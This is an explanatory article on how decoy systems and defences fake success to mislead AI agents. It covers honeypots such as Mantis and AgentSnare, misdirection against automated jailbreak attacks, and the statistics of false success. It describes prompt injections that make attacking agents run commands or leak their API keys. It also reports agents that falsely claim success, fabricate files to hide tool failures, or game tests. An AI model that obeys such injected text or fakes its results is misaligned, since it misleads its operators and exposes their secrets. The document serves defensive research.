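# Environments that fake success: how a target can mislead an AI agent that judges its own results

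## What does it mean to fake an agent's success?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it judges that the task is done. People use agents to write software, buy goods, gather research and test computer systems for weaknesses. In all of these jobs, the agent learns what its actions achieved mainly from the responses of its target, which is the website, program or model it acts on. Whoever runs the target therefore controls most of what the agent can know about its progress, and can mislead the agent by sending back signs of success when it has achieved nothing.

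Suppose a security agent is given the task of breaking into a company's customer site. It finds a login page that the company's security staff set up as a decoy, and submits a fragment of database code in the email field. On a carelessly written site, the database would run the code and let the visitor in without a password. This technique is called SQL injection, after the language most databases use. The decoy returns a session token, the string of characters a site issues after a login to recognise the same visitor's next request. The token has the right length and format, so the agent reports a break-in and stops. But the account does not exist, and the token does not give access to anything.

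A penetration test is an attack that a site's owner has authorised to find weaknesses before a criminal does. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent carrying out such a test maps the target, tests guesses about where it is weak, interprets the responses, checks whether a weakness can be exploited, and writes a report. The same agent chooses the probes and decides what the responses prove. It uses each response to choose its next action and later as evidence for its final claim, so a single forged response can make both wrong.

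### The agent loop and the success criterion

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program puts the user's request into a prompt, the text the model reads, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model responds with a message instead of a tool request. That message ends the turn, and Bolin writes that at this point, "From the agent's perspective, its work is complete."

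Nothing in this cycle compares the agent's final message with the state of the world. The agent can run its own check before it stops, but that check is another tool call, and its output also enters the prompt as text. If an opponent runs the server that returns this output, the opponent has written that part of the prompt.

The success criterion is the test that the agent, or a program attached to it, uses to decide that the task is done. In the example it was roughly "the login page returned a working token". Security researchers often state their criteria explicitly. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) gave their attacking agents a brief with eight possible impacts, such as reading a secret file or running code on the server, any one of which counted as success. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and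 colleagues (2026) count authenticated access, remote command execution or an interactive shell (a prompt where the intruder can type commands) as verifiable progress on a genuine machine. A decoy can imitate the outward signs of all three.

Some systems use a judge, a model or program that scores whether an attempt succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers who test agents, calls this role a "grader". A grader may be code that looks for an exact string or queries a database, a language model that scores the run against written standards, or a person. The evidence the judge works from matters most here. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the agent's actions and the target's responses, so a judge that reads only the transcript sees any forged response the agent saw.

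The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Developers who build a test can check the database because they own it. An agent that attacks or buys from somebody else's server usually can't check that server's records.

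Let *s* be the true state of the world when the agent stops, and *o* be everything the agent has read by then. The goal is a condition on *s*, for example that the agent has access to the customer accounts. The criterion is a condition on *o*, since *o* is all the agent has to go on. An opponent who controls *o* can therefore satisfy the criterion without changing *s*. False success occurs when the criterion is met but the goal is not. In the opposite case, concealed success, the agent reaches the goal but the target's response makes the attempt look like a failure.

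| | Goal reached | Goal not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion met | real success | false success |
| Criterion not met | concealed success, if the target's response hides the result | ordinary failure |

Whether a run counts as a false success depends on exactly how the goal was stated. In the defence that Roh and colleagues built, a router sends visitors it identifies as attackers to an isolated copy of the application, where an exploit (a working method of attack) may really work. If the goal was to show that the software has a security hole, the agent has succeeded, but if it was to get into the company's live system, the agent has a false success even though the exploit works.

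### Decoys and the four forms

Defenders were faking intruders' success before language models existed. A honeypot is a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attackers and record what they do. *An Evening with Berferd* describes how Cheswick improvised one at AT&T Bell Laboratories in January 1991. An intruder tried to make the laboratory's mail system send him its password file, which would have contained scrambled passwords. Cheswick mailed him a fake file whose passwords, when unscrambled, read "why are you wasting your time". When the intruder returned and submitted commands to create an account for himself, Cheswick simulated the computer's responses by hand to make the intruder think the commands had changed the password file. Cheswick kept a list of decisions about the imaginary machine, such as that it was badly run and terribly slow, to keep his responses consistent.

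*Optional Traps* (2026) says that defenders have long used honeypots and honeytokens to detect intruders early. A honeytoken is a smaller decoy than a honeypot, a fake credential or record whose use reveals an intruder. The paper also describes recent work arguing that agents may be especially easy to deceive because they act on whatever text the environment returns. The definition of false success does not depend on that empirical claim.

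A target can produce a false success in four forms:

- Invented proof: the decoy login page returns a session token for an account that does not exist.
- Invented artefact: the agent downloads a password file or a secret key, and the defender made it up.
- Invented completion message: a shop displays an order confirmation and records no order.
- A response built to satisfy a judge: a chatbot returns harmless text that an attacker's scoring model marks as forbidden instructions.

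The forms overlap. A session token is both proof of login and something the agent can carry away. It may be more useful as the latter, because the agent can try it on another page and see whether it grants access. A completion message gives the agent less to test, and checking it means looking at the record behind it. For tasks that modify data, WebArena, a set of test tasks for browser agents cited in Anthropic's guide, confirms in the site's own records that the order exists, whereas a weaker test would accept the confirmation page.

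In the judge-directed form, the opponent targets the scoring and may never deal with the agent's own reasoning. Many automated attacks on chatbots work by trial and error. One model writes a prompt meant to draw out forbidden material (a jailbreak), the chatbot responds, and a judge scores the response. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's judge as a function S_j and the true verdict, which the attacker cannot consult, as S_g. The judge is imperfect, so it scores some failed jailbreaks as successes (S_j = 1 and S_g = 0). Their defence searches for responses that cause this error and sends them back in place of a refusal.

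### What the opponent gains

The most obvious benefit of a convincing fake success is that the agent stops, because it doesn't learn that its attempt failed. Zhao and colleagues point out that an ordinary refusal gives this information to an attacker who works by trial and error, and the attacker can use it to write a better prompt.

An agent that does not stop may still waste its budget. Agents have limited time, tool calls or money for running the model, and Xie and colleagues treat the attacker's problem as how to spend these resources, since the agent cannot use on a genuine machine what it has already used on a decoy. Deception also takes the defender's time. Cheswick hoped to spend less time leading his intruder on than the intruder spent trying to get in, but he admits that in the long run the intruder won that contest. Language models can now do the improvising, but a powerful one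 is expensive to run, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, trained a small model to invent the contents of their decoy.

An agent can also reveal itself by using a decoy. Ordinary customers have no reason to log in with a planted password or to request a page that exists only as bait, so a defender can treat anyone who does as an intruder. Once an agent uses one decoy, the router that Roh and colleagues use sends all of the agent's later requests to the isolated copy, even if the agent has not yet claimed any success.

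The last gain is a false report. Roh and colleagues note that an attacker that reports a planted secret "tells its operator something false". If the operator is a criminal, the defender has protected the real system and may have given the criminal worthless data. In an authorised test, the same false report is a fault. The client pays somebody to repair a vulnerability that does not exist, and may conclude that the testers examined the real login page when they never reached it.

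Wang and colleagues divide a defender's aims into delay, divert and defuse, and measure each one. Delay is the share of the agent's tool calls that the decoy absorbs. Divert is the share of the agent's actions that stay inside the decoy once the agent has entered it. Defuse is the share of the agent's attempts to declare the task complete that rest on decoy evidence. Only defuse counts false successes. A decoy could score well on the other two against an agent that never claims to have broken in, so we can infer little from a high delay score about how often the agent mistook a fake for a real result.

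### Neighbouring problems

Concealed success needs different remedies from false success, though the same opponent may use both tactics. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent tries a database attack on a login page, and the site accepts the login and issues a token. A program between the site and the agent then replaces the response with a notice that the email or password is invalid. The site is still vulnerable, but the agent sees a failed login. A tester misled this way may leave a real vulnerability out of the report, and a reviewer who checks only the agent's claimed successes will not find it.

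Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent obeys as an instruction. *AgentVisor* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker is the user and types the instruction, from indirect injection, in which the attacker hides it in a web page or email that the agent will read later. A decoy may contain such text. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes honeypots from late 2024 that used injected instructions to make an attacking agent reveal or sabotage itself. It also describes a later design that answers the agent with fake responses that build on each other. This design can work without instructions, because it supplies false facts and leaves the agent to draw the conclusion.

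The difference matters for defence because developers increasingly train models to resist instructions that arrive inside data, and a filter can look for those instructions. A forged session token contains no instruction, and an agent can't work if it ignores the results of its own actions. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, call this the grounding paradox, because relying on outside sources makes a model less likely to invent things but more exposed to anyone who controls those sources. They also describe a trap that works even if the agent believes nothing false, in which fabricated references cite one another in a loop and a research agent follows them until it runs out of steps.

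Agents also report successes that never happened even when nobody is trying to fool them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for any mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the actual state of the environment. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of it. This definition is broader than faked success because it covers mistakes from any source, and the cases Advani studies involve no opponent. In those cases, the agent's own tool calls would often have shown that the action did not take place. More careful reading can correct such errors, but not those caused by a well-made forgery.

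In related cases, the agent does the misleading. *DecepEval* (2026) gives the example of an agent that claims a successful download after the tool has clearly reported that the file does not exist. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, describe agents that hide a broken tool's failure from the user by guessing the result or fabricating a file. A fabricated file looks much like an artefact invented by the target, and someone who sees only the final report could not tell the two apart. The transcript would show whether the file came from the target or the agent.

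Reward hacking is the hardest related problem to distinguish from false success because it fits the same formula, in which the criterion is met but the goal is not. The formula therefore needs to specify who caused the mismatch. In reward hacking, the agent exploits a weakness in the test and passes it in a way the test's writers did not intend, whereas in false success the target exploits the weakness while the agent may be doing honestly what its operator asked. Evaluators guard against reward hacking with rules about the agent's conduct. In their later experiments, for example, Roh and colleagues accept a run as valid only if the agent did none of five things, including using a web-search tool and reading another run's files. A weak criterion allows both problems, but rules about the agent's conduct do not stop a target from forging its responses.

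## Why can the agent not tell from the target's responses alone?

A stricter success criterion helps an agent only if a real success and a fake give it something different to read. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows why. Written in odds, it is:

odds of real success after the response = odds before × P(response | real success) ÷ P(response | fake)

The two probabilities on the right form the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the response follows a real success than a fake one. Suppose that before an agent tries a login page, it thinks the page is three times as likely to be a decoy as a genuine, vulnerable page. If the genuine page would return a session token 90% of the time and the decoy only 10%, the ratio is 9, and a token moves the odds of a real break-in from 1:3 to 3:1. If the decoy also returns a token 90% of the time,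 the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:3, so the agent learns nothing from the token about which kind of page it is on.

A fake only has to match the real target in the responses the agent reads and in roughly how often they occur. A decoy can also be too easy to break into. If 30% of attempts on real vulnerabilities succeed and 99% of attempts on decoys do, success is less than a third as likely on a real vulnerability as on a decoy, so an agent that gets in should become less confident that the break-in is real.

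A defender who can choose what the attacker sees has a reason to push the ratio towards 1. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) treats the contest as a signalling game, in which one player knows a fact and sends a message about it, and the other acts on the message. Here the defender knows whether a machine is a honeypot or a production system, which real users depend on. The attacker sees only how busy the machine looks, and the defender can fake this with programs that imitate a user. Pawlick and colleagues find that if the defender gains from the attacker's wrong guesses and faces no penalty for lying, there is no equilibrium in which the message always reveals which kind of machine it is, because the defender would do better by sending the other message. In a pooling equilibrium, the defender sends each message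 as often for a honeypot as for a production system, so the attacker learns nothing from it.

The attacker may still learn something from leaks, such as signs that a deception program is running. Pawlick and colleagues add a detector that raises an alarm with probability β when the defender lies and with probability α when the defender tells the truth. The alarm is informative only if β is larger than α, meaning the likelihood ratio β/α is above 1. When nearly all machines are real, or nearly all are decoys, the attacker's best choice is the same whether or not the alarm sounds, so the number of decoys matters as well as their quality. In a numerical example from *Deception by Design* (2015), an earlier model of the same kind of game, the defender's payoff jumps when the share of honeypots rises from 40% to 41%, because the attacker's best response changes at that point.

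### How many claimed successes are real?

Positive predictive value is the share of claimed successes that are real. It depends on how good the success criterion is and on how common real successes are among the things the agent tries.

In an invented example, an agent sends 1,000 probes to a company's systems, and 10 of them hit real flaws. The agent's success criterion catches 9 of these and wrongly accepts 1% of the other 990, or about 10. The agent therefore makes about 19 claims, of which about 48% are real. The share is this low despite the 1% error rate on failed probes because failed probes far outnumber successful ones.

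Now the company turns 50 of the 990 into decoys that satisfy the criterion 90% of the time. The agent still finds 9 of the 10 flaws, but the decoys add 45 false claims, and the share of its claims that are correct falls to about 14%. If someone checks five of the claims at random, the chance of finding at least one real flaw falls from about 96% to 53%.

A second check helps much less if decoys can pass it too. If it passes 95% of real flaws and 5% of everything else, including decoys, the share of claims that are real recovers to about 76%. If decoys also pass 95% of the time, the share is only about 17%.

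| Expected number of claims | No decoys | 50 decoys | Second check, decoys usually fail it | Second check, decoys usually pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 9 | 9 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Decoys | 0 | 45 | 2.3 | 42.8 |
| Other false claims | 9.9 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive predictive value | 48% | 14% | 76% | 17% |

The share of real claims in the last column is close to its maximum. There were five decoys for every real flaw before the agent read anything, and a check that passes both at the same rate leaves that ratio unchanged. More checks with the same weakness could remove the remaining ordinary errors, but the share of real claims would never rise above one in six. A tester who tried the second check only on ordinary failed probes would measure a 5% error rate and expect 76% of the claims to be real, when only 17% would be.

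Defenders ran into this problem first, when trying to detect intrusions. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even if a detector catches all 20, only about two thirds of its alarms are real when it flags one in 100,000 harmless records, and only about 2% are real when it flags one in 1,000. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a detector far more than the share of intrusions it catches. Decoys cause the same problem for an attacker, because each one raises the rate at which the attacker's test for success gives a false positive.

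Trying again does not help much either. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a language model that writes programs until one passes a set of tests, with no opponent trying to mislead it. They took programs that had passed the thin tests in a common collection of coding problems and ran them on a much longer set of hidden tests. Some failed, and weaker models produced more of these false positives. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. If a stronger model's first attempts are correct more often than a weaker model's passing programs, the weaker model cannot catch up with any number of attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated the link between a model's accuracy and its false-positive rate on three collections of coding problems.

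Stroebl and colleagues also added a penalty for wrong answers. When the penalty for a false positive equaled the benefit of a correct program, or was several times larger, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero. Problems that take many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a wrong program is more likely to pass the tests, so the successes an agent gets by persisting are the least reliable. The false positives in their study came from incomplete tests, whereas an opponent can choose where to place them and has every reason to put them where the agent is looking.

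### Refusal and misdirection in one model

*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) applies this reasoning to automated attacks that use a judge. In each cycle, the attacker sends *N* prompts to the target, and every response that the judge scores above a threshold becomes a candidate. The attacker then verifies up to *K* candidates by a slower, more reliable method, often by hand. This verification budget, *K*, is usually small. A cycle succeeds if at least one verified candidate is actually harmful.

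The target has a defence that inspects each response before releasing it. The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | probability that the target's unfiltered response to an attack prompt is harmful |
| α_D | probability that the defence flags a harmless response |
| β_D | probability that the defence misses a harmful response |
| α_A | probability that the attacker's judge accepts a harmless response |
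| β_A | probability that the attacker's judge rejects a harmful response |
| γ | probability that the attacker's judge accepts a deliberately misleading response |

Start with a defence that refuses whenever it flags something. A harmful response reaches the candidate list if the defence misses it and the judge accepts it, which has probability qβ_D(1 − β_A). A harmless response reaches the list if the defence lets it through and the judge accepts it by mistake, with probability (1 − q)(1 − α_D)α_A. Refusals add nothing, because Soosahabi and Namsani assume that the judge always recognises them. The judge's positive predictive value, η, is therefore:

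η = qβ_D(1 − β_A) ÷ [qβ_D(1 − β_A) + (1 − q)(1 − α_D)α_A]

If the attacker verifies *K* candidates, the chance that all of them are worthless is (1 − η)^K. The attacker's chance of success in a cycle is then at most:

P(at least one candidate) × [1 − (1 − η)^K]

The attacker can bring the first factor as close to 1 as it likes by sending more prompts. The attempts don't have to be independent, as long as each attempt before the first candidate has at least some fixed chance ε of producing one. The probability of *N* failures in a row is then at most (1 − ε)^N, which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows.

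Soosahabi and Namsani then take the worst case for the defender, q = 1, where every prompt would produce a harmful response without the defence. The judge then has no harmless responses to mistake for harmful ones, so every candidate is genuine and η = 1. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker's probability of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − β_D(1 − β_A))^N. For example, if the defence misses 1% of harmful responses (β_D = 0.01) and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of those (β_A = 0.1), the attacker succeeds with probability 60% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. If the defence missed a tenth as many, the attacker would need about ten times as many attempts for the same probability of success.

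Misdirection changes what happens to the flagged responses. As in the defence that Zhao and colleagues built, a harmless fake success replaces each one, and the judge accepts it with probability γ. These fakes join the candidate list, adding γ[q(1 − β_D) + (1 − q)α_D] to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top. At q = 1:

η = β_D(1 − β_A) ÷ [β_D(1 − β_A) + γ(1 − β_D)]

If the defence and judge stay the same and γ is 0.7, only about 1.3% of candidates are genuine. (For the fakes that Soosahabi and Namsani built, the average γ ranged from 0.43 to 0.98, depending on the judge.) An attacker that verifies one candidate per cycle succeeds at most 1.3% of the time, and one that verifies five succeeds at most 6% of the time. Sending more prompts doesn't raise these limits, because it adds real successes and fakes in the same proportion.

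The cap holds for a fixed *K*. With the same numbers, an attacker who could verify 50 candidates would succeed in just under half of its cycles, and one who could verify 500 would almost always succeed. Misdirection therefore forces the attacker to do more slow verification, whereas refusal only required more automated attempts, which take little effort.

The contrast between misdirection and refusal also depends on q = 1. At lower values of q, the judge sometimes mistakes harmless responses for successes, which limits the attacker's success under refusal too. Suppose that α_A and α_D are both 1% and the attacker verifies five candidates. If half of the prompts would work on the undefended target, the attacker succeeds in up to 96% of cycles under refusal and about 6% under misdirection. If only one prompt in a hundred would work, the attacker succeeds in less than 5% of cycles under refusal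 and about 2% under misdirection. Soosahabi and Namsani justify the worst case, q = 1, by pointing to prompts that an attacker has already found to work on other models. A defender should plan for such prompts, but the claim that refusal sets no limit holds only when q = 1 or when the judge never accepts a harmless response.

Misdirection gives no extra protection against the first attempt. A single prompt that works elsewhere gets through with probability β_D(1 − β_A) under either defence, because the defence must detect an attack before it can mislead the attacker.

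The attacker can respond by using a stricter judge, which accepts fewer fakes (lower γ) but also rejects more real successes (higher β_A). Soosahabi and Namsani's formula suggests that the attacker should often accept this loss, though they present it as a limit on the attacker. If a stricter judge lowers γ from 0.7 to 0.1 while β_A doubles from 10% to 20%, the share of candidates that are genuine rises from 1.3% to about 7.5%. When they combined six judges under a range of rules, the strictest rule gave the highest cap on the attacker's success.

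The result depends on several assumptions. One is that the defence's errors and the judge's errors are independent, given the true nature of the response. If the harmful responses that slip past the defence are also the ones the judge fails to recognise, the attacker does worse than the formula gives. The result also depends on verification always being right, and on the misleading responses always being harmless, so that the defence never hands over real forbidden material by accident. The model covers one cycle at a time, so it leaves out how a false success in one cycle would spoil the prompts the attacker writes in the next.

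The most important assumption is that the attacker has few chances to verify its results. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude settings where the attacker can check every attempt directly and easily against the outside world. They note that misdirection may not work in ordinary software attacks, where the attacker can see whether it has obtained a key. *K* is then effectively as large as *N*, and the cap disappears. This exception applies only if the attacker can try the key somewhere the opponent does not control. If the key opens another machine inside the same honeypot, that does not show that it works anywhere else.

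### What reports from elsewhere can add

An agent that doubts the target's responses needs another source of information, and a result from reinforcement learning shows what kind would be enough. A reinforcement learning agent moves between states, the situations it can be in, and learns from a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward of a state from the reward that the agent observes there. A corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The mathematics is the same whether a fault or an opponent caused the wrong reading, and whether the reading is too high or too low, so it covers concealed success as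 well as false success.

An agent's regret is the amount of true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows which environment it is in. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, no strategy can reduce its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible strategy. The proof pairs any world whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 with a mirror image, in which a state truly worth *r* is worth 1 − *r*. It then chooses the corruption so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and whatever it earns in one it misses in the other. The robot might avoid the shower because the reward it observes there looks suspicious, but it has no better grounds for trusting the reward it observes when it bakes a cake.

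This first result makes a strong assumption by allowing corruption in every state. Everitt and colleagues therefore also study an agent that knows corruption is rare and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true reward. They construct environments in which the observed reward is wrong in only two states, but the agent can't find out which two and still settles in one of them. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average loss approaches 99% of the reward available.

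Choosing at random offers partial protection. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that collects all the states with a high observed reward and picks one at random, instead of going straight to the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average loss is at most about 6%. This guarantee requires many good states, few corrupt ones, and an agent that can stay in the state it picks. In security testing, decoys can easily be too common for the guarantee to hold. In the example of the 1,000 probes, decoys outnumber real flaws five to one, and a random pick from the agent's claims is a real flaw only 14% of the time.

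The agent cannot tell because it learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-observing". A corrupt state can therefore show a high reward, and the agent will observe nothing in other states that contradicts it. They compare this with decoupled feedback, in which the agent can receive reports about one state while it is in another.

Their smallest example has two states, A and B, each worth either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. Under ordinary feedback, the agent reads only the value of the state it is in, and it gets 0 for A and 1 for B. Either reading could be wrong, but not both, so the agent can't tell whether the true values of A and B are 0 and 1, 1 and 1, or 0 and 0. Under decoupled feedback, the agent reads both values in each state, and both times it gets 0 for A and 1 for B. These values could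 be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the agent can conclude that they are right.

The general theorem assumes that at most *c* states are corrupt and that the agent can keep moving between all states. The agent can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, it can get a report of the reward from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*c* different states. A safe report could be a careful human evaluation when the agent is back in the laboratory. Without a safe report, the agent can take a majority vote of more than 2*c* reports, because at most *c* of them can be wrong. If two may be wrong, for example, the agent needs five. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) developed the idea into training methods for agents that can influence all of their own feedback, and applied them in complex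 simulated 3D environments.

The vote works only if the limit *c* holds, which is hard to guarantee against an opponent. Everitt and colleagues point out that without such a limit, an agent can't distinguish a world where no state is corrupt from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way. If one company runs all ten pages that confirm a login, they count as one source, because the company can falsify them all at once. The agent therefore has to count the parties who could have forged the reports, and it can't determine that number from the reports alone.

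## How do decoy systems persuade an attacking agent that it has broken in?

To make an agent believe that it has broken in, a defender has to attract it to a decoy, let it "exploit" something there, and keep the decoy's responses consistent. Newer systems also adapt the decoy to what the agent does. Researchers have built several such systems since 2024. Most of these researchers measured whether the real target stayed safe, but far fewer counted how often the agent wrongly reported success.

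### Mantis and CHeaT

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that runs fake services beside the real ones on the same machine. One is a file server that lets anyone log in without a password. Another is a login page open to SQL injection, which displays a database error to suggest that it does not check its input. Pasquini and colleagues chose services that often appear in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into deliberately weak machines to find a hidden string. Language models learn about hacking partly from public material on these contests, so an agent is likely to try such services early.

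Mantis waits until the agent has compromised the decoy, then adds a prompt injection to the decoy's next response in a form that a person looking at the screen would not see. Waiting helps because the break-in confirms that the visitor is hostile, and because agents are easier to manipulate once they have made some progress, as Pasquini and colleagues found. The injected text either keeps the agent busy with pointless actions or leads it to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

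Mantis was more than 95% effective in tests with models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A test counted as a success if the agent failed to compromise the real machine and the sabotage worked, so this figure does not measure how often agents reported a break-in.

CHeaT, the tool presented in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), automatically inserts traps into a network. Most of its 15 techniques need no prompt injection and instead exploit weaknesses of language models, such as their biases, their limited memory and the way they break text into pieces. Some techniques hide real assets, some plant honeytokens designed to catch a model, and some keep the agent in a loop. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report a 100% success rate in protecting 11 capture-the-flag machines.

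In a later test, similar traps did not reduce an attacking agent's success rate. Wang and colleagues, who built AgentSnare, defended 15 web applications with a combination of 13 fixed traps drawn from Mantis and CHeaT. The applications came from CVE-Bench, a benchmark that packages real, published vulnerabilities as test targets. The attacker was PentestGPT, a publicly available penetration-testing agent, which ran on four recent models in turn, with three attempts per model at each application. PentestGPT succeeded at least once in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application, the same number as with no traps.

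The agents ignored six of the 13 traps because those six were unrelated to the weakness they were investigating. They tried five others, such as fake accounts, but gave up on them after one or two checks. The last two failed because the agents already had a working route into the real application. This was not a replication of CHeaT, since the machines and agents were different and Wang and colleagues were arguing for a rival design. But the failures show that a convincing decoy has to fit what the agent is looking for, survive a check, and offer a next step.

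### Attracting the agent

An agent that already has a way in has little reason to explore. In the first experiment in *Optional Traps*, a debugging page leaked the real key to a service that exports records. The agent, which ran on a small model with 9.7 billion parameters, could also reach a fake internal interface and a backup file containing a fake key, but it requested neither. In both sessions, one with fixed decoys and one with adaptive decoys, it read the real key and exported the records within six requests. Two sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but they prompted a redesign that replaced the real key on the debugging page with a fake one. In 19 of 20 later sessions, an agent whose instructions mentioned the page used the fake key.

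AgentSnare also puts its decoy where the agent is likely to look. A program in front of the real application announces a maintenance login in page headers, comments and other places that testers routinely inspect. The program leaves the application unchanged, including its real flaw. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) instead uses web addresses that the application does not use in normal operation but that an agent surveying the site can find.

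Roh and colleagues used language models to plan the decoys. Before any attack, one agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places an attacker might target. A second agent designs fake pages, hints that lead to them, and honeytokens. Automatic checks reject a plan if, for example, one of its fake pages has the same address as a page on the real application. Planning took 7 to 16 minutes and cost about $2 per application.

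A decoy can also make the agent work for a reward. *Say Shibboleth* gives the example of a fake deployment service that offers access credentials but first requires a written record of the change the visitor wants to make. The agent writes the record to get the credentials, so the defender does not need a prompt injection. The writing style then helps the defender work out which model the attacker is using. Combined with any model name the agent gave, the style identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

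The same approach works against honest testers. Many sites use single sign-on, where a separate login provider checks who the visitor is and sends the result back to the site. An agent testing such a site has to follow the link to the provider to test anything behind the login. TROOPERS's *Counteroffensive AI*, the abstract of a security-conference talk, describes how an attacker can exploit this by planting references to a fake provider in forum posts, support tickets or user profiles. The agent finds a reference while surveying the site and tries the credentials its operator gave it.

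The fake provider returns a plausible error, such as a notice that the password has expired, instead of reporting success. The agent thinks it has nearly succeeded, so it keeps trying other credentials, and the attacker collects everything it submits. A list of approved providers would stop this on some sites, but not where a company runs its own login service that the list's author did not know about. The abstract recommends giving testing agents accounts that serve no other purpose and changing the credentials immediately after the test. It gives no measurements, so we do not know how often the trick works.

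### Letting the agent break in

After its apparent break-in, an agent may find anything from a few forged responses to a complete working system. In AgentTrap, a language model writes the decoy's responses, which at first show only weak signs of a flaw. These signs get stronger if the agent keeps probing and refines its input. Once the agent seems committed, the decoy prompts it for an API key (the secret that lets a program use a paid service such as a language model), as if the exploit needed one. An agent that falls for this looks up its own key and sends it to the defender.

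AgentSnare gives the agent a fake computer. The maintenance login opens a command prompt, where the agent can read files, query databases, and find passwords that let it reach other machines, which are also fake.

Roh and colleagues use an isolated copy that runs the same software as the real application, so they do not have to invent a system. The router classes each visitor as normal, suspect or confirmed. Input that looks like an attack, or a burst of requests for missing pages, makes a visitor suspect. Using a honeytoken, opening a fake page or attacking one of the predicted weak points confirms the visitor as an attacker, and the router never reverses this decision. The copy has its own storage and a fake secret, but an exploit that works on the real application should also work on the copy, so the likelihood ratio for a successful exploit is close to 1 by design. In seven runs, however,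 an agent that could run commands on the copy was able to see internal names that differed from those on the real system.

### Keeping the responses consistent

A language model can imitate almost any service, but it may contradict itself. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) measured how realistic such imitations are. They gave five inexpensive models the specifications of 16 small web services and had each model make up the services' responses. As a baseline, they wrote honeypots that followed fixed rules. Four attacking agents tried to reach a specific goal on each service, such as deleting a database table, with five repetitions. The agents knew that the service might be a honeypot and could stop if they thought it was.

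The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the model-run honeypots and 30.7 to the rule-based ones. They recognised the model-run honeypots in 24% of runs on average, and the rule-based ones far more often. Recognition rates mean little without false alarm rates. In one comparison, an agent called Gemini CLI flagged 33% of honeypot runs and 26% of runs against real applications, so it was only about 1.3 times as likely to flag a honeypot as a real application.

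Agents that recognised a honeypot often pointed to responses that conflicted with earlier requests, and to slow replies. Median reply times ranged from 3 to 14 seconds, depending on the model. Attempts to speed up the honeypots showed how much consistency matters. With one fast model, reusing stored responses cut the delay from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds but raised the recognition rate from 50% to 79%. Leaving out the conversation history when it seemed unnecessary raised the rate to 82%.

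Extra instructions also made the honeypots easier to recognize. When Vero and colleagues instructed the honeypots to insist that the application was secure, agents stayed longer, sending 102 requests on average, but the recognition rate rose from 24% to 45%. With instructions to attempt prompt injections, the rate rose to 50%, and the injections often failed. This suggests that the approach Mantis used in 2024 has become less reliable, although Mantis attempted injections only after a break-in, while these honeypots could attempt them earlier.

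AgentSnare tries to avoid contradictions by keeping a ledger, an automatic version of the list that Cheswick kept for his imaginary machine. The ledger records every file, account and service that the decoy has revealed, and every change that the agent has made. When the agent explores something new, a small language model proposes a response and the facts needed to support it. Before the agent sees the response, an ordinary program checks that it fits the command, agrees with the ledger, follows rules such as file permissions and reveals no real secrets. If the response fails this check, the agent gets an error message that contains no new facts.

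For example, an agent may open a configuration file and find the address of an internal database and an account name. The ledger now contains the file, the database and the account, so they will still be there if the agent checks later. The program handles requests about known facts without calling the model, which also makes the decoy faster. The median response time per command was about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 attackers at once.

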